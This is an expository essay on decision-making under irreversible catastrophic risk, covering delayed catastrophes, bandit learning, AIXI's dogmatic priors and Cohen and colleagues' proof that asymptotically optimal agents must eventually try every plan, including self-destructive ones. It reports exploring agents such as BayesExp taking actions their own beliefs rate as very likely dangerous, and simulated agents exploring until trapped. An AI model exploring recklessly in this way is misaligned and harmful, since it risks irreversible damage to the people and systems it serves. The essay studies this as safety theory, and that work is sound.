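In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. The planner triggers a catastrophe if the stock passes an unknown threshold, but the catastrophe occurs only after a random delay, and until then the planner can't tell whether it has been triggered. They compare this to skating on thin ice. The skater can still turn back after the first crack, and the harm when the ice breaks depends on how far away the shore is.

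They define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that past experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't yet occurred. Suppose the agent in the uniform example has just gone from 0.2 to 0.5, and a triggered catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of occurring each year. The legacy starts at 0.375 and, if no catastrophe occurs, falls to 0.16 after five years and 0.06 after ten. The calculation is the same as for a trap that fires only sometimes. A recent experiment therefore leaves a larger legacy than an old one of the same size, and two planners with the same stock may need different policies because one of them reached it faster.

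To find the best policy, Liski and Salanié begin with two simpler planners. One is sure that nothing has been triggered so far, and the level at which this planner would stop raising the stock is the *experimentation target*. The other is sure that the catastrophe is on its way, and the level this planner would aim for is the *damage target*. Let g(Q) be the net gain from raising the stock slightly above Q if there were no catastrophes, and let D(Q) be the damage from a catastrophe that occurs at stock Q. Let h(Q) be the probability, per unit of extra stock, that the next small increase crosses the threshold if it hasn't been crossed yet. With a discount rate r and an average rate λ at which triggered catastrophes occur, the two targets are the levels at which

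experimentation target: g(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] h(Q) D(Q)

damage target: g(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] D′(Q)

The factor λ/(λ + r) discounts the damage because it comes later. A planner at the experimentation target weighs the risk of causing the entire damage D, while a planner at the damage target can't prevent the catastrophe and considers only D′, the extra damage from one more unit of stock.

If the damage depends little on the stock, the damage target is the higher of the two, because a planner who expects the catastrophe gains little by holding back. Liski and Salanié's first theorem shows that, in this case, a planner who starts from a low stock should raise it steadily and then stop for good somewhere between the two targets. At the stopping point, the gain from going further equals an average of the two costs above, weighted by the legacy. The larger the legacy at that point, the higher the final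 stock. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, because if the catastrophe is probably coming anyway, the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. In one of their pandemic simulations, the experimentation target is 50 infections and the damage target is 110, and planners with a larger initial legacy let infections rise further before stopping. In a simple model of carbon budgets, a planner whose legacy is above a critical value never stops emitting and so is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

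Their second theorem covers cases where damage rises so steeply with the stock that the damage target is below the experimentation target. A planner with a large legacy should then cut the stock, so that the catastrophe does less harm if it comes. As time passes without one, the legacy shrinks and the planner can let the stock rise again. If the highest level the planner has ever tried is below the experimentation target, the stock eventually passes that level and approaches the target, so experimentation can stop for a while and then resume. If the highest level tried is above the target, the planner returns to it and goes no further. The legacy affects how deep and how long the retreat is, but not where the stock ends up. The theorem excludes planners who would choose to go past every possible threshold.

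In a pandemic, this policy looks like a strict lockdown that the planner later relaxes. Too many infections will cause the health system to collapse, but the planner doesn't know the threshold. In a simulation that gives high priority to saving lives, the planner starts with 230 infections and immediately imposes a full lockdown if there is any legacy. A larger legacy leads to a longer lockdown, but infections return to 230 whatever the legacy's size, unless the health system collapses.

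Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had looser rules than Finland and Norway during Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, which they interpret as a belief in a large legacy. This explanation fits only their first theorem, because under the second, a planner who thinks a collapse is probably on its way should impose a stricter lockdown.

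Diekert also considered delays and argued that an agent should still experiment once or never. The main difference from Liski and Salanié's model is whether the agent can reduce the harm while it waits. In Diekert's model, the agent loses everything in the disaster, so it gains nothing by retreating when it fears it has already crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié's planner retreats, and later starts again, only when a lower stock would make the catastrophe less harmful.

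Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study an agent that cannot retreat, because everything it does adds to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe that ends all further rewards can happen at any moment, but the agent doesn't notice when it passes this point. It can stop adding to the stock only by giving up its income, so the best policy is to slow down rather than stop. In the cases where the possible tipping points have an upper limit, the agent eventually passes that limit too.

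Guillouet and Martimort identify three influences on how fast the agent should go. The agent should hold back while the tipping point may still be ahead, because passing it is irreversible. Survival makes it more likely that the point is still ahead, which is another reason to hold back. Once the agent is almost sure that it has passed the point, it has little left to protect and should return to whatever works best in the short run.

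In one of their examples, the short-run best level of activity is 2, and the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is already past the tipping point and a 10 percent chance that the point lies at a stock of 10. This agent starts with an activity level of about 1.85, while an agent that knows the point is at 10 starts at 0.59. After surviving about five units of time, the first agent has lowered its probability of being past the point from 90 to about 6 percent. Its stock is also closer to 10 than the second agent's, and from then until its stock reaches 10, it is the more cautious of the two.

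Surviving makes this agent more careful and Liski and Salanié's locked-down planner less careful, although both learn that a catastrophe is probably not on its way. The planner was holding back to limit the damage from a catastrophe already in progress, so it now has less reason to hold back. The agent could do nothing about such a catastrophe except enjoy the time it had left, so it becomes more careful now that it has a future worth protecting.

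## Can a false warning go untested forever?

An agent that refuses a risky test gets none of the evidence about the danger that it would get by taking the test and surviving. In the trap example, the agent gives the new act a 0.2 probability of being a trap, so it keeps taking the safe act. The safe act yields 1 per period whether or not the new act is a trap, so the agent learns nothing about the new act from this reward. After a thousand periods, it still gives the new act a 0.2 probability of being a trap. If the new act is in fact harmless, the agent has lost 0.1 in each of those periods and will keep losing it.

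In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the economist David Levine distinguishes passive learning from active learning. We learn passively by seeing the consequences of what we do anyway, and actively by trying something else. A Bayesian agent will try something else only if it expects to gain more from the trial than it loses. Danger can deter it from trying, and so can a small loss of income.

### Settling for the worse option

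Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller that doesn't know how much its customers will pay. Each price is like one option in a bandit problem, because the seller learns how well a price works only by charging it. Rothschild found that even a seller with the best possible policy may settle on the wrong price forever. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experimenting, which is the profit a seller gives up by charging a price it expects to do worse.

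Suppose a shop's usual price earns 0.5 per customer on average. At a new price, each sale earns 1, and a customer buys with probability 0.7 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The shop thinks strong and weak demand are equally likely, and its discount factor is 0.9 per customer. Its best policy is to try the new price and give it up once refusals outnumber sales by two. If demand is strong, the new price is better, but the shop still has a (0.3/0.7)², or 18 percent, chance of giving it up. About half of that chance comes from the first two customers both refusing. Whenever the shop gives up the new price, it assigns a 16 percent probability to strong demand, and sales at the old price will never change that probability.

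This happens in any standard bandit problem, where one option's payoffs give no information about another's. Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that as long as the agent discounts future rewards, there is always some chance that its best policy will settle on a worse option. Patience makes this less likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shop would give up only once refusals led by four, and its chance of wrongly giving up would fall to 3.4 percent. With a factor of 0.999, it would wait for a lead of seven, and the chance would be 0.3 percent. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof that learning is complete when the agent doesn't discount.

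Fudenberg and He (2026) prove in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that, under broad conditions, a Bayes-optimal agent's average loss per period shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient (as its discount factor approaches 1), even in the worst case. The main condition is that the agent's prior is spread over all the possible payoff probabilities. If the prior instead puts positive probability on one exact value, the agent may use a worse option forever.

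In their model, every option stays available whatever the agent has done before. In the trap example, an earlier act can make some options unavailable, so even a very patient agent will never test the new act.

### Giving up after a failure

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stop exploring although nothing threatens it. One act always pays 0.5. The other either never pays, or pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second act never paying and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it starting to pay at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. Its discount factor is 0.9, and the values below are discounted averages per step, so 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

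Suppose the agent tries the uncertain act at step 0 and gives it up if it gets nothing. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and gets 0.5 from then on. The plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never trying the act is worth only 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

Now suppose the agent tries the act at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later steps had a total prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the posterior probability of "never" is 102/103. To be generous to exploration, assume that if the act is ever going to pay, the agent will get 1 from the moment it tries again. Even then, trying again is worth at most

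(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent returns to the familiar act. It faces the same comparison at every later step, because taking the familiar act gives it no information about the uncertain one. If the uncertain act starts yielding rewards at step 101, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on.

By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to make the agent stop. A more patient agent keeps trying longer, but with any discount factor below 1 it eventually stops too.

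There is no trap here, because the agent loses 0.5 only once if a try fails and can return to the familiar act on the next step. It stops exploring because a 1-in-103 chance of something better isn't worth even that small loss. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking, although such an agent can't be asymptotically optimal, which means being guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in every environment.

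### The dogmatic prior

The agent in that example explored before it gave up, but a fear of disaster can keep an agent from exploring at all. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, and more to those with shorter programs, so its prior depends on the programming language. This dependence does little harm if an agent only has to predict a sequence, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. But they prove that for an agent that acts, the choice of language can determine its behaviour.

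Their proof starts with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and any ordinary prior of this kind. They then define a punishing environment, which produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent does anything else, its reward is 0 forever. A *dogmatic prior* mixes the punishing environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, for a small positive number ε. The punishing environment therefore has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or 91 percent if ε is 0.1.

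An agent that follows the policy can never lower this probability, because everything it observes is equally likely in the punishing environment and under the ordinary prior. If it deviates, it assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to getting 0. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to earn more than ε on average. If the agent comes to expect less than that, it risks little by deviating and may do so.

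For an agent with this prior, deviating is a risky test. The disaster has a value of 0 and a harmless deviation is worth at most 1, so by the formula for risky tests, an agent whose policy earns s should never deviate if it assigns punishment a probability above 1 − s. This threshold is 99 percent for a policy that earns 0.01 and 10 percent for one that earns 0.9. Leike and Hutter need extreme priors because their theorem also covers very bad policies, but an agent that is already doing well can get stuck even if it thinks punishment is much less likely.

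In one example, an agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next bit in a sequence. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. With a dogmatic prior built around this policy, the agent keeps getting two bits in three wrong.

An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes the false warning in this task. Leike and Hutter call such an agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". When the policy is about to name the wrong bit, the agent expects almost nothing from obeying, so it names the other bit. The reward it then gets shows that the warning was false. A patient agent expects to earn a third of all future rewards if it obeys, so it has much more to lose by disobeying. But a short horizon doesn't help in every task. If a policy gives a steady reward of 0.5, even an agent that looks one step ahead may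 not deviate, because the threatened punishment begins with the forbidden act itself.

Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages that produce dogmatic priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. These languages don't make ordinary environments much harder to describe. With ε at 0.01, a program from the original language needs at most seven extra bits. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn still converges to the true value, but its beliefs about what would happen if it deviated may stay wrong forever.

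Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend this result to agents that count themselves as part of the environment and predict their own actions as well as their observations. They prove that for any set of deterministic policies in any environment with several agents, each agent can hold beliefs under which its policy is optimal and which its observations never contradict. Observations limit only what an agent can believe about the events it actually sees, so it can still believe that any deviation from its policy would bring a catastrophic loss of reward.

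They prove the same for ordinary agents, which leave themselves out of their models. Unlike Leike and Hutter's theorem, this result doesn't require the policies to earn a minimum amount, because an agent that is certain it will get nothing if it deviates has no reason to deviate, even if it earns nothing now. Both results show that such beliefs are possible, but neither shows that they are common.

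### Lightning and the river

In a group, people's beliefs also affect what others get to observe. In what economists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone does what is best according to their own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything they observe. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if people acted differently. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which of these false beliefs can last when people are patient enough to experiment.

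Fudenberg and Levine take their example from the Code of Hammurabi, an ancient Babylonian set of laws. Its second law required an accused person to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was executed and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to rely on a false belief that the river is more likely to drown the guilty than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the Babylonians needed such an elaborate procedure when they could have taught people that lightning kills criminals. They answer that patient people would discover the truth about lightning but might never discover the truth about the river.

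Suppose that a crime brings a benefit of 2 and any punishment a loss of 10. In each period lightning strikes one person in ten, whether or not they commit crimes, but young people grow up believing that it always strikes criminals. Committing a crime leaves them 7 worse off than staying honest if they are right, and 2 better off if they are wrong. In the second case they can repeat the crime in every period, which is worth 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. If one crime is enough to settle the question, a young person should try it as long as the belief has at least a 3.4 percent chance of being false. More patient people need even less doubt. They commit a few crimes, find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and continue committing crimes.

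The river example has two people, a suspect who may commit a crime and a witness who then accuses either the suspect or someone innocent. The accused goes into the river and drowns half the time, guilty or not. If the accused survives, the witness receives the penalty of 10. A false accusation brings the witness a benefit of 2, perhaps by getting rid of an enemy. Everyone knows how often the guilty drown but wrongly believes that the innocent never do.

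Young suspects experiment with crime, as they did with lightning. Witnesses accuse them truthfully, and half of the accused drown, so a suspect loses 3 on average from each crime. The suspects correctly learn that crime leaves them worse off, and they stop. After that, only the young commit crimes, so a witness rarely has anyone to accuse.

A witness who tells the truth loses 5 on average. A witness who lies loses 8 if the innocent never drown, but only 3 if they drown as often as the guilty. Lying is therefore worse than telling the truth by 3 if the common belief is true, and better by 2 if it is false. Whether a lie is worth trying depends on how often the witness could use what it taught them. The table shows how much doubt about the belief would justify testing it with a lie, assuming one test settles the question.

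| Person considering a test | How often they could use the answer | Doubt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect who fears lightning | Every period | 3.4% |
| Witness, if crime is constant | Every period | 1.5% |
| Witness, if crime is rare | One period in 1,000 | 58% |

A witness with no future at all would need 60 percent, so when crime is rare, the information is worth almost nothing. Witnesses therefore keep telling the truth and never see what happens to an innocent person in the river. Their honesty keeps crime unprofitable and rare, so the false belief remains untested.

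Fudenberg and Levine also consider a version with no river, in which witnesses have nothing to fear from lying. The witnesses lie, the guilty go free, and crime is worth committing. The false belief about the river keeps witnesses honest.

More generally, patient people will discover their false beliefs about the direct results of departing from their normal behaviour. A false belief can last if it concerns a choice that people face only after someone else has departed from normal behaviour. Whether it does depends on people's priors, and Fudenberg and Levine prove only that it can last under some priors.

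Fudenberg and He have since strengthened the first half of this result. Earlier proofs that patient people reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, assumed that lifetimes grow faster than patience. Fudenberg and He drop this assumption, so the belief about lightning can't last even if patience grows faster than lifetimes. They find an exception when people closely link their beliefs about how someone would behave in different situations, because what they see in ordinary life can then make them less and less willing to experiment.

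The belief about the river survives only if crime stays rare. Crime is rare in the model because long lives make young experimenters a tiny part of the population. *Superstition and Rational Learning* notes that if some crimes happened for other reasons at a fixed rate, sufficiently patient witnesses would test the belief and it would collapse. The belief also survives only if witnesses can't create their own opportunities to test it, for example by committing a murder and blaming someone else. Public suspicion of people who keep making accusations helps preserve the belief by making repeated tests harder.

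The argument about lightning also assumes that whoever tests the belief can use the result. In the model, a punished player loses 10 and continues to play, but lightning and rivers kill people. Fudenberg and Levine reply that the players could represent families or criminal gangs, which remember what happened to their members. Losing one member is terrible for a family but doesn't end its learning, so the test is recoverable. This reply doesn't apply to a person who can learn only from their own experience. Crime is a risky test for that person, and patience gives them no extra reason to try it. A false belief that lightning kills criminals could then last as long as the belief about the river.

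### What the agent's own record can't show

An agent that has obeyed a warning for years and prospered has evidence that the safe act is safe. It may also feel that its caution has paid off, but it would have prospered just the same if the forbidden act were harmless, so its record is not evidence that the forbidden act is dangerous.

A refusal can therefore be Bayes-optimal even when the warning is false. Suppose a hundred agents are in the trap example, each with a different untried act, and 20 of these acts are traps, as a probability of 0.2 would suggest. If all the agents refuse, the 80 with harmless acts lose 1 each and the 20 with traps avoid losing 10 each. Together they are 120 better off than if they had all taken the new act. No agent can tell from its own record whether its act is a trap, because all of them have earned 1 per period.

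The agents also can't tell from their records whether 0.2 was the right probability. If only five of the acts were traps, their records would be the same, but they would have done better to take the new acts, because refusing would mean giving up gains of 95 to avoid losses of 50.

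## What happens to an agent built to find the best policy in every environment?

A Bayes-optimal agent can keep believing a false warning forever because everything it does depends on its prior. A designer who doesn't trust any particular prior might want a stronger guarantee that the agent will end up with the best policy whatever environment it is in. If some mistakes are permanent, no agent can fully meet this standard, and trying to meet a weaker version is dangerous.

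### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it gets a reward of 1 in every period, and behind the other it gets 0. The two possible environments differ only in which door gives 0, and the agent sees nothing beforehand that would tell them apart.

Take a policy that chooses the left door with probability q. If the right door is the trap, the policy's expected regret is 1 − q per period. If the left door is the trap, it is q. The average over the two environments is

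[(1 − q) + q]/2 = 1/2

This holds for every q. An agent that always goes left does perfectly in one environment and gets nothing in the other, while an agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of one half in both.

Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI, used the "HeavenHell" example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* to show that no single agent can do well in every environment. An untried act might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues draw the same lesson in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

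The problem would be easy if the agent could come back out. It would try one door and switch after a period if it got nothing. A wrong first choice would lose it one period's reward, so the average regret per period would be 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.005 with a factor of 0.99. Learning theorists call a set of environments *learnable* if a single learning method's regret per period approaches zero in all of them as the agent becomes more patient. The two-door environments are learnable only if the agent can come back out.

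A prior can be unlearnable in the same sense. An agent that is 90 percent sure the left door is the good one should go left, but its expected regret is then 0.1 per period, however patient it is. In the trap example, an agent that refuses the new act has a 0.8 chance of losing 0.1 per period, which gives an expected regret of 0.08. Taking the act carries a 0.2 chance of losing 1 per period, which gives 0.2. Refusing is the right choice, but no policy gets the expected regret below 0.08. Priors that include traps are generally unlearnable unless the agent can find out enough about the trap before it has to choose, for instance from a sign on the door.

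For this reason, most proofs that an agent will learn to do well assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review has the agent periodically return to the start. Other work assumes that the environment is ergodic in the sense described earlier, which theorists also call *communicating*. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm for this case whose regret grows with the logarithm of time, so lengthening a run from a thousand steps to a million only roughly doubles the regret. (In a Markov decision process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and act.) No reasonable algorithm can do better in the long run. The paper leaves open what happens without the assumption.

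A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent can converge quickly to the best policy if every state is *escapable*, meaning that the agent can get from it to the states the best policy keeps visiting. The room behind the wrong door is not escapable, so it violates this assumption too.

### Optimal from here on

Hutter responded to the two doors by counting the choice of the wrong door as a single wrong decision, however many rewards the agent would miss as a result. He thought this was fairer, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. An agent would then be asymptotically optimal if the proportion of its decisions that are wrong shrinks to zero, and he claimed that AIXI would achieve this in every environment that matters.

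Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, replaced this idea with two precise definitions. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far. Let V\*(h) be the most that any policy could expect to earn from then on, as a discounted average per step, and let V(h) be what the agent's own policy can expect to earn. The agent's shortfall is

V\*(h) − V(h)

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average shortfall so far shrinks to zero in every such environment. For example, suppose an agent has learned which act is best but still tries a worse one at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its shortfall jumps back up each time, so it fails the strong version. It can still meet the weak version, because these steps make up a shrinking fraction of all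 its steps.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. Once an agent has gone through the wrong door, both it and the best policy earn 0, so its shortfall stays at zero. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent that leads itself into an inescapable "hell" would therefore count as optimal, and think this is probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues consider such a standard unsuitable where errors are permanent, because a robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

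Bayes-optimal agents can fail even this standard. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof works because AIXI eventually stops exploring, like the agent that gave up on an uncertain act after getting nothing at step 100. Meulemans and colleagues cite the dogmatic prior as another way for AIXI to fail. But Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic Markov decision processes, where every mistake is recoverable, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead over time.

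Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal across a class that contains every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Suppose that one act always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives none. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next three steps carry 27 percent of the weight in the agent's average, so taking the unrewarded act three times in a row means a shortfall of at least 0.13. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some point it never takes the unrewarded act three times in a row again.

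Suppose a second environment is the same up to that point, but afterwards the useless act gives a reward of 1 on the third consecutive use and every consecutive use after that. The agent never again takes the act three times in a row, so it sees no difference and gets at most 0.5. If it took the act at every step, it would get nothing twice and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Its shortfall in the second environment therefore never falls below 0.31.

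An agent that explores at random can avoid this problem. If its probability of exploring falls to zero, so does the expected loss from exploring. But if the probability falls slowly enough, long runs of exploration keep happening, and the agent eventually discovers the effect of taking three useless acts in a row.

Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that are strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. All three form beliefs as a Bayesian would but explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent does. The *Thompson sampling* agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. *BayesExp* explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. Both are weakly asymptotically optimal. *Inq* explores at random,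 with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discount factor is constant.

Leike and Hutter point out that exploring this much requires BayesExp to take some actions that its own beliefs imply are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger comes from the standard itself, not from the design of any one agent. Their main step is a result they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Under an assumption about the environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every plan that a computer could follow for a fixed number of steps, and will do so infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps coming up and that a computer could recognise.

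To see why, suppose that an agent regularly passes a lever. It pulls the lever five times, gets nothing, and never pulls it again. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's discounted average reward never rises above 0.9 in this environment. Imagine another environment that behaves the same until the sixth pull and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The agent never makes a sixth pull, so it would have the same experiences and act the same way in both environments.

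The agent may be right to leave the lever alone in the real environment, but in the imagined one a sixth pull is worth 1 every time the agent passes the lever. The agent is earning at most 0.9, so its shortfall on these occasions never drops below 0.1. A computer that could simulate the real environment could also simulate the imagined one, so the imagined environment belongs to the class in which the agent must succeed. The agent therefore has to pull the lever a sixth time. The same argument applies to the seventh pull and every later one. Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by adding one step at a time.

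The argument holds however unlikely the imagined environment is. A Bayes-optimal agent would weigh the small chance that a sixth pull leads to paradise against the chance that it leads to disaster. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every environment in the class, so it must eventually test even a possibility to which it assigns a probability of one in a trillion.

The lemma relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, under which no sequence of acts in the real environment brings the agent's discounted average reward arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent can still get the maximum reward infinitely often. For instance, if it gets 1 on every other step and 0 otherwise, its discounted average stays below 0.53 with a discount factor of 0.9. Without the assumption, an agent that already earned almost 1 would fall only slightly short of the best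 it could do in the imagined environment, so it could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption is false.

Their main theorem follows quickly. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some plan, carried out in some recognisable situation that keeps coming up, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most

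(1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε at 0.001, this probability is 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. It tends to zero however small ε is. So any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The result is slightly milder for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent: the event either happens or stops being accessible on a steady fraction of steps.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent will either destroy itself or eventually lose any real chance of doing so. They call an agent that has lost this chance incapacitated, because people and other capable agents in the real world nearly always have some way to destroy themselves. Even a pen gives a person this ability, they note, as mental hospitals recognise. They acknowledge that the label doesn't suit every agent, since a chess program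 that can't destroy itself hasn't lost anything.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, and it doesn't specify when either will happen. An agent could work well for a million years before it tries the fatal plan. After that, it still satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality, since no policy could do better from that state.

Theorists already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic environments fall into traps in other environments. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, yet still leads to destruction or incapacity.

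They also tested the three agents in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Some cells had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and about a fifth of the cells had traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The agents began by treating each cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. All three explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, which let a mentor do its exploring, got more reward than any of them.

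The formula for risky tests shows how reckless this exploration was. Even if every unknown cell that wasn't a trap led to a dispenser, entering one would gain an agent at most 0.75 per step. An agent that was earning nothing should therefore have entered only if it put the chance of a trap below 0.75/30.75, or 2.4 percent, but the agents started with an estimate of 25 percent.

### Do real agents need to try everything?

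Cohen presented the paper in an Alignment Forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One reader doubted that the result applies to ordinary life. People know roughly where rewards come from, the reader argued, so they don't wander around looking for piles of cash on the pavement. The theorem is about an agent that has to do well in any possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows the laws won't change can do well without exploring so exhaustively.

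Cohen agreed that there is a best policy for the true environment and that a person could follow it. But people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and Cohen argued that realistic uncertainty forces us to "either forego knowledge (and potentially good policies) or destroy ourselves".

The theorem's proof works only if the agent must succeed even in the environment where a sixth pull leads to paradise. If the designer can rule out such environments, the agent doesn't have to keep pulling the lever. But the designer's knowledge has to be about the danger in question. Even with only two possible environments, as in the two-door problem, an agent that knows all of physics is no better off unless it can work out from physics which door is the trap.

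Cohen's reply is too strong for a single decision. In the trap example, an agent that gives the new act a 1 percent chance of being a trap should try it, and will very probably be fine. The reply is more convincing for an agent that keeps taking such risks. If it takes a hundred of them, each with an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, its chance of surviving them all is 37 percent.

Another reader, summarising the paper for a newsletter, thought some exploration can still be safe. People try new foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident that the food won't kill them. An agent with a good enough model of the world could explore in the same way, by running only recoverable tests, whose results it can't yet predict but which can't do lasting harm. This is a sensible policy, but it isn't asymptotically optimal, because the agent never learns about anything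 it has classed as too dangerous to try.

Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring, yet they conclude that we may need more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. A reader raised a further objection, asking why they didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead.

Cohen answered that parenting and Bayes-optimality go together, because the simplest kind of parenting would help an agent that is already Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimality alone guarantees little, because it depends heavily on the prior. Cohen accepted that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it would strike the right balance. If parents can steer the agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe, it makes sense to use them.

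This answer gives an agent facing the two doors no reason to depart from Bayes-optimality. If the agent thinks the left door is probably the good one, it should go left, and no rule for exploring will help it choose better. Parenting helps by improving the agent's beliefs before it reaches the doors, or by keeping it away from them. The objection is therefore right about how an agent should choose, but as Cohen argues, choosing well by its own beliefs isn't enough to make an agent safe.

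Cohen and colleagues write that parents similarly try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic for years, so that the child can explore and recover from most mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

A commenter on the post asked whether theorists could prove a weaker guarantee that is still useful, without falling back on maximising expected utility. Cohen didn't think there was a good answer, and could suggest only a guarantee that the agent will eventually do at least as well as a mentor. The commenter found it hard to avoid expected utility. If we ask only for good average performance over the environments we consider likely, we have already chosen a prior, and the best agent by that standard is the Bayes-optimal one.

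## What if the estimated probability of disaster is wrong or unknown?

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses well by the standard of its own prior, so a bad prior can make it reckless or far too timid. The danger is greatest when the possible disaster is very bad. In the trap example, where the disaster is worth 0, the agent should take the new act only if the probability of a trap is below 1/11, according to the threshold formula. If the disaster is worth −1,000 instead, the threshold drops to 1/1,011.

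Suppose one expert puts the probability of a trap at 1 in 500 and another puts it at 1 in 5,000. If the disaster is worth 0, this disagreement doesn't matter, because both estimates give the new act an expected gain of nearly 1. If the disaster is worth −1,000, the first estimate gives an expected loss of 1.02 and the second an expected gain of 0.80. People can rarely check such small probabilities against experience, and a mistake in the reasoning behind an estimate may be more likely than the disaster.

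An agent that trusts both experts equally can average their estimates. The average is 0.0011, slightly above the threshold, so the agent should refuse. This average is over five times the lower estimate and more than half the higher one. Doubts about a very low estimate therefore tend to make a Bayesian agent more cautious.

### Losses without a limit

The threshold falls as the disaster gets worse. For a disaster worth minus one trillion, it is about one in a trillion. If there is no limit to how bad a disaster can be, then any positive probability, however small, is enough to rule out the act if the disaster is bad enough.

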